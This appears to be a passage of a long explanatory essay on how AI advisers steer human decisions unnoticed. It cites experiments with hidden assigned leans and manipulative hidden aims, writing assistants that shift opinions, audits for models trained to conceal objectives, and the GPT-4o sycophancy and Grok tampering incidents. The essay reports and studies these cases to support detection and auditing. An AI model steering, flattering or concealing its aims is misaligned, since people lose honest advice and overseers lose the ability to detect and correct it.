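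KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to promote that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

On the four analytical choices, they picked the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time, so the effect of its lean is the difference between two probabilities:

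P(choosing an option, if the agent favours it) − P(choosing it, if the agent favours the other) = 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice either way.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched to the agent's side 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced people. With only 50 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and beginners.

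An analyst who considers two options equally good has little reason to resist the agent's suggestion, and arguing takes time, so following it was not necessarily careless. But the two options could lead to different advice for the board.

### How four choices settled a fifth

The agent also had a randomly assigned lean on the final recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it. This result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than five.

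One reason is that fifty analysts made 200 analytical choices but only 50 recommendations, so chance could obscure the result for recommendations much more.

The other reason is that the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation. According to another report on 凤凰网, *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. If those choices put the benefit at 7 per cent, an analyst can hardly recommend ending the service, whatever the agent says at that point. If they put it at 1 per cent, the analyst can hardly recommend expanding it. The final coin matters mainly when the estimate is close to the threshold.

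Herdağdelen and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone. Among analysts who recommended either expanding or ending the service, the predictions were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was not part of the registered plan, and it used at most 50 recommendations to study 16 possible combinations of leans, so the exact figure could easily change in a larger experiment. But the explanation makes sense because the board's threshold left so little room.

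So a municipal director who examines only the final recommendation is checking the step where the adviser had the least direct influence. An analyst working on a school plan also has to choose whether to measure cost per pupil or per building, how many years of figures to use, and whether to count the cost of extra buses. The director may never hear that anyone made those choices. KIberblick points out that a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none, because none of the options is wrong.

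### What the analysts noticed

The analysts could see that the agent had opinions, since it argued for them in the conversation. According to KIberblick, none of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned those opinions. They probably had no way to tell, because each analyst met only one version of the agent, with one set of leanings and sensible reasons for all of them.

The analysts were less clear about how the agent had affected their own decisions. Afterwards they remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

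People asked why they chose a method usually give a reason for the method, and few would add that a colleague had suggested it, so the 15 per cent figure probably doesn't reflect concealment. The answers are still misleading for anyone who uses them to find out where a decision came from. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

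Professionals misjudge other influences too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' judgements followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the listed price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

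Timing may help explain why the analysts felt that the choices were theirs. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no view yet, so they could not have noticed the agent changing their minds. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, so, as with an omission error, the analysts would have had to look for that argument themselves.

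### Leans that nobody assigned

The biggest limitation of this experiment is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might mention its preferred option only once, and people might then follow it less. But ordinary agents do lean one way without being told to. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, as KIberblick reports. If it had tossed a coin for each decision, any particular set of five would have come up in about 3 per cent of runs.

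Those defaults matter most when many offices use the same agent. Suppose 100 cooperatives each hire an analyst, the agent has the same four defaults everywhere, and each analyst follows each default 86 per cent of the time. About 55 analysts would follow all four defaults (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55), compared with about six if they had tossed coins. A board that compared its report with others would see that most used the same method and could take the agreement as confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warned of such false consensus, which could also weaken the independence of reviews of AI safety.

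Analysts might agree with the agent for good reasons. Its defaults could be the choices that most experts would make anyway, and it seems to have improved the quality of the work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6 per cent of the analyses done with AI and 55 per cent of those done without it, and the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the comparison group was only 11 people, so 55 per cent is six analyses, and those people had chosen to work without AI. Even if the true benefit is much smaller, few employers would give it up because the agent leans one way, if that causes no visible mistakes.

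Defaults can also depend on what the data are supposed to be about. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave unaltered AI agents the same election data, labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, and asked them to draw their own conclusions. Across tasks in elections, medicine and geopolitical forecasting, the study found strong evidence that labels pushed the agents' analyses towards the underlying model's prior beliefs. Using background knowledge can be sensible, since a statistician would also consider whether a country's figures are trustworthy. But an office sees its data under only one label, so it can't tell how much the label affected the agent's conclusion.

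The Anthropic experiment has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly, which stops people from picking whichever analysis looks best afterwards, but only after 17 participants had started. That is a real weakness, though choosing a favourable analysis is unlikely to explain a rate as far from 50 per cent as 86. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rate would be similar for an official who has worked on schools for 20 years and knows the buildings.

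### Advisers told to push the worse option

The farm analysts had two defensible options, so following the agent's lean was not a mistake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested advisers whose hidden aim was to make people choose badly. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. The worse purchases included a product that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription.

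Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes this aim as a score in the adviser's instructions, with 100 points if the person ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. A third adviser had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

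| Outcome | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a worse option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a worse option, personal problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the adviser helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, personal problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
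| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive, personal problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8 per cent for the neutral adviser. In both sets, people quite often moved to a worse product after talking to an adviser that was trying to help them. With the second adviser, 61 or 62 per cent did so, and the hidden aim therefore accounts for about 26 to 33 percentage points of that figure.

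Most people gave no sign of noticing. The share who suspected something may be higher than the table shows, because Sabour and colleagues counted only people who brought up ulterior motives without being asked. People can also call an adviser helpful while distrusting it a little, since a biased salesperson can still explain what a product does.

Adding psychological tactics to a hidden aim did not reliably sway more people than the hidden aim alone. The tactics may have made people more suspicious about purchases, but the figures work out to 11 of 38 people suspicious with tactics and five of 38 without, a difference that could be chance. If the difference is real, an adviser that avoided flattery and pressure could steer people just as well and would be harder to catch.

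The decisions were hypothetical, so participants had no real money or friendships at stake. The journal *PNAS* published the study in September 2026 under a more cautious title, which refers to people's "preferences" rather than their decisions.

### Suggestions in the writer's own text

An AI adviser can also lean one way while helping someone write. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and their answers to a later opinion survey shifted the same way. Most of them described the suggestions as balanced, and those who already agreed with the assistant were the least likely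 to notice its slant.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, involving 2,582 people in total, on political subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Again, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that it was biased or that it had influenced them. The suggestions changed opinions more than reading similar arguments did. This is worrying for offices where staff draft with AI, because an official who would have questioned a slanted briefing may accept the same points when an assistant suggests them a few words at a time.

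The researchers also tried warning people about the bias before they wrote and telling them about it afterwards. Neither clearly reduced how much people's opinions changed.

### Labels that name the tactic

Similarly, the sponsored labels in the e-book experiment helped people identify the promoted books but did little to change which ones they chose. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. They designed a chat interface called DISARM that goes beyond disclosure. It interrupts the conversation with a notice that the adviser may be manipulative, labels particular messages, highlights the wording, and explains the adviser's tactic and the hidden aim it could serve.

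In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden aim, and some of them used DISARM. The beliefs of people who used DISARM moved 78 per cent less towards the system's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't. DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased and the adviser as less reliable.

These labels may have worked where the writing assistant's warnings failed because DISARM points to a specific sentence while the reader is still deciding what to make of it. A warning before or after the task leaves people to find the slanted sentences themselves. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their subjects and advisers. In an earlier trial of DISARM with 12 people, one participant said the adviser had seemed to be "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the labels named the behaviour. Participants mostly ignored a side panel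 that listed every tactic, because it held too much information.

The same trial showed that people can notice manipulation without help if it is crude enough. Several participants recognised the manipulation in the first version of the adviser, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. Any figure for how many people notice a slanted adviser therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers tried to hide the slant.

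DISARM would probably not have helped the farm analysts much. It looks for tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, whereas their agent made an honest case for one side. A useful label would have to include the missing alternative, perhaps that measuring yield against cost could reverse the result. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Nobody has yet repeated the farm experiment with such an agent, so we don't know how far the 86 per cent would fall.

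It is also unclear how people would react to false alarms. Every adviser in the main DISARM experiment was manipulative, so more distrust was always an improvement. A tool that often labelled sound advice as manipulative could lead an official to reject a good adviser or ignore the labels.

### Persuaded or just going along

People can follow an adviser that leans one way because it has convinced them, or because agreeing is easier than arguing. An analyst whom the agent persuaded to use a particular measure of productivity would choose it again next month without the agent. An analyst who only went along might choose differently, and might never have thought the agent's reasons were especially good. An office could find out what the second analyst thinks by asking for an independent view and allowing time for it. This is less likely to counter the agent's influence on the first analyst,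 who now sincerely holds the agent's view and will defend it.

Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the Anthropic experiment can't show whether analysts were persuaded by the agent or just went along with it. Analysts who repeated its arguments may have believed them or may just have needed something to write. Those who switched sides when the agent disagreed with them may also have done so for either reason. The researchers also checked whether people recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate, which would be a fairly good sign of going along. The agent's lean raised the rate of such contradictions by 23 percentage points, but this could well be chance (p = 0.110).

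The e-book experiment has the same gap, because it recorded which book people chose but not what they later thought of it. Sabour and colleagues come closer to filling it by having people rate every option before and after the conversation. A change in those ratings suggests that people's preferences actually changed. But people gave the second ratings right after talking to the adviser, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit the advice.

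The writing experiments are the best evidence of persuasion, because people's views had shifted in a survey they answered afterwards without the assistant. Accepting a suggested sentence, by contrast, may be pure convenience. The assistant's arguments may not fully explain the shift, because people sometimes adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. A stronger test would be to survey the same people again weeks later, or to give the farm analysts a similar dataset without an agent and see whether they still made the choices that the coin flip had determined.

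## Could auditors or the public detect the steering?

Someone who compares many decisions might detect steering even when the people advised don't. The researchers in the farm experiment could do this easily because they knew how every coin had landed. But an auditor or a journalist isn't told which way an adviser is supposed to lean.

### How many decisions an auditor needs

Suppose a bank uses an AI adviser to assess loan applications, and an auditor suspects that it favours people in towns over equally good applicants in the countryside. The bank approves 50 per cent of rural applications and 55 per cent of urban ones. That gap could be a lean or it could be luck. To find out, the auditor needs roughly this many applications from each group:

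n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no lean and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lean that exists (80 per cent power).

| Approval rates | Applications needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | About 39,200 |
| 50% and 55% | About 1,560 |
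| 50% and 60% | About 385 |
| 50% and 70% | About 90 |

A large bank might decide 3,120 applications in a few weeks, so an auditor with its records could find the five-point lean. That lean would be worth finding because it means 5,000 extra loans for every 100,000 urban applicants.

A gap between the groups doesn't prove a lean, because urban applicants may earn more. An auditor who can use the adviser can test for a lean by submitting the same application twice and changing only the address. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran a similar test on salary estimates in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. When they replaced an ordinary job title with an AI-related one and kept every other detail, the models' estimates rose by about 10 per cent. This kind of test finds a lean in the advice, but to find steering the auditor also needs the loan officers' final decisions, because the officers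 may have overruled the adviser.

Auditors can also find leans that don't exist. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, someone who tests 20 should expect about one false finding. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they often aren't. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the final data from *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an experiment in which language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. When he treated the 21,828 choices as independent, there seemed to be strong evidence that a model prefers its own writing to that of other models. But choices by the same model about the same writer's texts were correlated, and once he allowed for this, the apparent preference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

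Even with that many choices, the experiment could not detect a preference smaller than about four percentage points. More choices would not have helped much. Żatuchin calculates that going from 200 to 3,000 choices per pair of models would raise the chance of detecting a five-point preference from 66 to 85 per cent, and that going from five models to eight would do the same. For similar reasons, an auditor would learn less from 1,560 loans from one branch than from the same number from many branches.

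### Decisions that happen once

With a treaty, an auditor has only one decision to examine. If an unbiased adviser would recommend signing half the time and an adviser with the strongest possible bias toward signing would always recommend it, the biased adviser is only twice as likely to recommend signing, so no statistical test can reliably tell the two apart from that one recommendation.

The auditor could instead ask the adviser about a thousand invented treaties and measure quite precisely how far its advice on them leans. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether the adviser had treated the real treaty the same way, or whether the minister would have signed it anyway.

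A plan to close eight schools is an intermediate case. If half of a municipality's schools are rural, chance alone would produce a plan that closes only rural schools less than once in 250 plans. But rural schools are often small, so an unbiased adviser might have picked the same eight. Comparing plans from several hundred municipalities could show whether bias or school size explains the pattern, but perhaps only the supplier would have all the plans, as Fujitsu had Horizon's fault records.

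So this method works for loans, benefit claims and job applications, where an institution makes thousands of similar decisions and someone keeps the records. It can't show whether an adviser steered a single decision, such as one about a treaty.

### Asking several models

An outsider can ask several AI models the same question a minister asked, much as Thomas Nicely checked the Pentium chip's division by running the same calculations on other computers. A bias that only one model has should stand out.

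However, models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

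Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what a panel of such models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel contains about this many independent votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

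Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that choosing models from different companies does very little to stop them accepting the same false claims. In one test, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. That share rose slightly when the researchers read the models' judgements in another way.

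Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that outsiders can run without knowing any right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But the check catches only contradictions, so a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes. An adviser that always favors closing the rural school would pass too.

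The data that Żatuchin reanalysed contain an example of a shared bias that comparing models would miss. Every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. Someone who compared only the models would see general agreement that GPT-4 writes better descriptions.

On questions of value, models may differ more. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 leading models with 25 American physicians on 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. It used their choices to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave to four values. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Four models gave the patient's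 autonomy a weight of 6 to 13 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group. Comparing models would reveal a lean like that, but it wouldn't establish which weight is correct.

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*. They asked 16 models to write an interpretation of psychotherapy cases that have several defensible readings. By a standard measure of diversity, the 16 texts amounted to 1.69 distinct interpretations, hardly more than the 1.43 they got by asking one model repeatedly. The required format may partly explain this, because it makes texts look alike. Models may also write similar essays but make different choices when they have to decide. An auditor should therefore probably ask each model for a decision as well as a written interpretation.

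### Keeping some decisions free of AI

Comparing decisions made with AI to decisions staff make without it can reveal a lean that all the models share. Most simply, the bank could pick one application in ten at random and have staff decide it without AI. To find a five-point lean, it would need about 870 decisions made without AI and 7,840 made with it. Random selection matters because staff who picked the cases themselves might keep the easy ones.

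*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared statistical analyses by two AI agents with analyses that human teams had done in a social science study. Two analyses by one agent typically had 70 per cent of their choices in common, compared with about 45 per cent for two human analyses. The other agent's analyses varied about as much as the human ones. Without the human analyses as a baseline, nobody could have said which agent's analyses were unusually similar to one another.

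The narrow agent also stayed closer to common human practice than the varied one did, so its narrowness didn't make it unusual. A comparison group can show that AI changed the decisions, but not that it made them worse. For example, if urban applicants do better with the AI adviser than without it, the loan officers may have been biased against them.

It may also be hard to keep the comparison group free of AI. The chief constable of West Midlands didn't know that his own force had used Copilot. Staff who have worked with an AI adviser for a year may also have adopted its preferences, as people did in the writing experiments, and will then apply them without it. The bank would find no difference between the groups, even though the adviser had influenced both. An institution should therefore record some decisions before it introduces the adviser. Those records stay fixed, though they become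 less useful as the applicants and the economy change.

### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, people can now check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A mathematician or an AI system can write the proof in Lean, a programming language, and a program then checks every step. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, even if a malicious AI system wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this removes the need to trust the model that wrote the proof.

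AI systems used this method on some very hard problems in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The proof shows that, under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Around 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

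The checker confirms that a proof establishes its stated claim, but people have to check that the claim is the one they care about. The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. OpenAI's agents proved two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their proof doesn't settle what happens without such a force.

This was a bigger issue with OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of physicists spent weeks examining the proof, even though a computer had already checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The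 committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof didn't properly credit earlier work, which proof-checking software doesn't test.

A proof checker also can't verify that a question was worth asking. OpenAI chose to work on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them, and later moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes because it looked the most promising. That may have been an excellent use of several million dollars' worth of computing, but Lean can't verify whether it was. At a Stanford symposium in the spring of 2026, mathematicians and AI researchers broadly agreed that deciding which questions matter is still up to people, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026).

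A town could get some benefit from the same idea. An AI adviser might prove that its plan is the cheapest one that keeps every bus ride under 45 minutes, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the adviser. But the proof would be just as valid if the adviser itself had suggested the 45-minute limit and left the cost of the buses out of its calculation.

Readers can also be left without an explanation. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes mathematicians using the proof assistant Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form people can follow. Mathematicians can wait a few months for that explanation, but a council that has to defend a school closure to parents needs the reasons at once.

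### Two leans that the public noticed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, far more sycophantic. The updated model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it supported delusions. Users complained, and by Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

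Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it and compared it with the old version on a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that those users seemed to like the new version. The update gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the comparison relied on the same sort of approval. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and released it.

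People noticed because the change was sudden and extreme. They had used the old version the week before, and they could tell that a silly business plan didn't deserve the praise it got. They also had a public standard to judge it by. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own guidelines had a whole section against sycophancy.

xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself away even faster. On 14 May 2025 it spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI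 Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed the company's review process.

When Grok mentioned South Africa in an answer about baseball, people could tell something was wrong without using statistics. Grok posted its replies publicly on X, so people could also see that other users were getting similar answers. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later published Grok's instructions. Outsiders can check these for bias, but they can't use them to detect bias that comes from training.

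A mild slant would have none of these features. Suppose an adviser had favoured one option 55 per cent of the time since its release, while always staying on topic and giving sensible reasons. Someone who asked it about ten close decisions would see it favour that option five or six times, just as they would with no slant. They would have no earlier version to compare it with, and most other people's conversations would be private. An auditor with a few thousand conversations could find the slant, but someone would first have to suspect it and know which option to count.

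The speed of these two discoveries is therefore good evidence that the public notices crude or sudden biases, but very little evidence about whether it would notice subtle and gradual ones. GPT-4o had 500 million weekly users, and the bias they noticed was that it flattered everyone.

### Audits for hidden aims

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four auditing teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model, which is all that most journalists and officials can do.

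Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, building 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models generally didn't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

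The investigator reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery. It was less reliable at finding some that appear only on particular subjects. An adviser that favours one country may give good advice about schools and loans, so an auditor has to think to ask about that country.

A serious audit could succeed more often than this, because the investigator was a fairly small model and stronger ones have come out since. It could also succeed less often, because the investigator knew that each model was hiding something and had ten guesses, while a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. An audit that finds nothing should make a municipality somewhat more confident in its adviser, but with success rates like these, it shouldn't be the only check.

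## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

An AI adviser that passes every audit can still end up making most of an institution's decisions if the people in charge no longer know enough to make them. Economists studied how decisions shift from bosses to subordinates long before machines were involved.

### Formal and real authority

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) who have to choose a project. The principal has formal authority and can overrule the agent. The projects look alike and at least one would be a disaster, so it makes no sense to pick one blindly. Both try to find out which project is which. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

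An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal does better to accept the agent's proposal than to guess, provided that their interests overlap enough. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing. The agent therefore decides in effect with probability

(1 − E) × e

Here the principal is a municipal director and the agent is an AI adviser.

| | E | e | Director decides | Adviser decides in effect | Neither |
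|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director studies the files, adviser is fair | 0.8 | 0.6 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Director is busy, adviser is very good | 0.2 | 0.95 | 20% | 76% | 4% |

The director has exactly the same formal rights in both rows. She can refuse any proposal, and her signature is on every decision.

Only some of these decisions involve steering. Suppose the director, if fully informed, would agree with the adviser nine times in ten. Then in about 1.2 of every 100 decisions in the first row, and 7.6 in the second, she ends up with an option she would not have chosen.

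In this model, as in the rule for when to check, a better adviser gives the director less reason to do her own work. Let B be what she gains from getting her preferred option, and α the chance that the adviser prefers it too. Becoming informed is then worth

B × (1 − α × e)

If α is 0.9, the benefit of studying the files is 0.46 × B with the fair adviser and 0.145 × B with the very good one. It falls by more than two thirds, but the files take just as long to read. So a rise in e tends to lower E, and both changes move real authority to the adviser. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both were true in Tromsø.

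Human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if their boss usually overrules them, so a boss who wants their ideas has to leave them some freedom. An AI adviser doesn't need this encouragement, but the human analysts working alongside it still do. They have little reason to dig for facts if their director reads only the AI's report.

Park applies the distinction to commercial AI systems and argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign off. Some of that authority then belongs to the vendor, whose priorities are built into the system.

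An organisation may never discuss whether to give AI authority over its decisions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models when AI replaces people in a hierarchy by comparing their costs for a given task, and explicitly leaves aside who holds the right to decide. A manager who compares only costs could transfer a good deal of real authority to AI by accident.

### How much people leave to AI agents

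Nobody can observe E and e directly, but AI companies can see how often people let their systems work unsupervised. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

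Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a person's instructions) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This seems right to me, though people who stay for 750 sessions probably liked the tool more from the start. Supervision then depends on users noticing problems. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which a user who has lost track of the work cannot do.

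The agent also stopped on its own, and in 35 per cent of those cases it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user makes the choice, but from options that the agent wrote, which is how Park expects real authority to pass from people to AI systems.

The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a bad change is usually easy to undo. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

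People do not always delegate more over time. Anthropic compared how people used Claude in August and November 2025. In August, for the first time, people handed tasks over to Claude more often than they worked on them with it. By November, The Decoder reports, the automated share had fallen to 45 per cent and the collaborative share had risen to 52 per cent. The share of conversations in which people gave Claude a task and took the result without further discussion fell from 39 to 32 per cent. Anthropic suspected that new features, such as memory and file creation, had kept people more involved.

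Three outside research groups later studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). That share depends heavily on what counts as consequential, and people can delegate important work and still read the result closely.

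### Research at the AI companies

AI companies hand over work to their own models, whose weaknesses they know better than anyone. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

"Led" here means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. This is the level below full autonomy on a scale that Anthropic took from the research organisation Epoch AI, which starts at no AI involvement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic arrived at its figure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind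 of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. No work reached full autonomy, but Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of it.

A model's ratings of its own importance are weak evidence, though the rise since February is too large to be mostly rating error. The bigger problem is that the index measures work on tasks and provides little information about who decides which tasks are worth doing. An AI system could lead a quarter of the work on a project without making any of the decisions about what the project should produce.

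There is some evidence that people remained in charge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed AI agents inside four leading labs and found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (cited in Kanke, 2026, *RTASTE*). However, the assessment dates from early 2026, before most of the increase that Anthropic reports.

The labs may have had good reason to keep those decisions. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. Another AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. Nearly half the proposals were sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiments the models proposed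 first.

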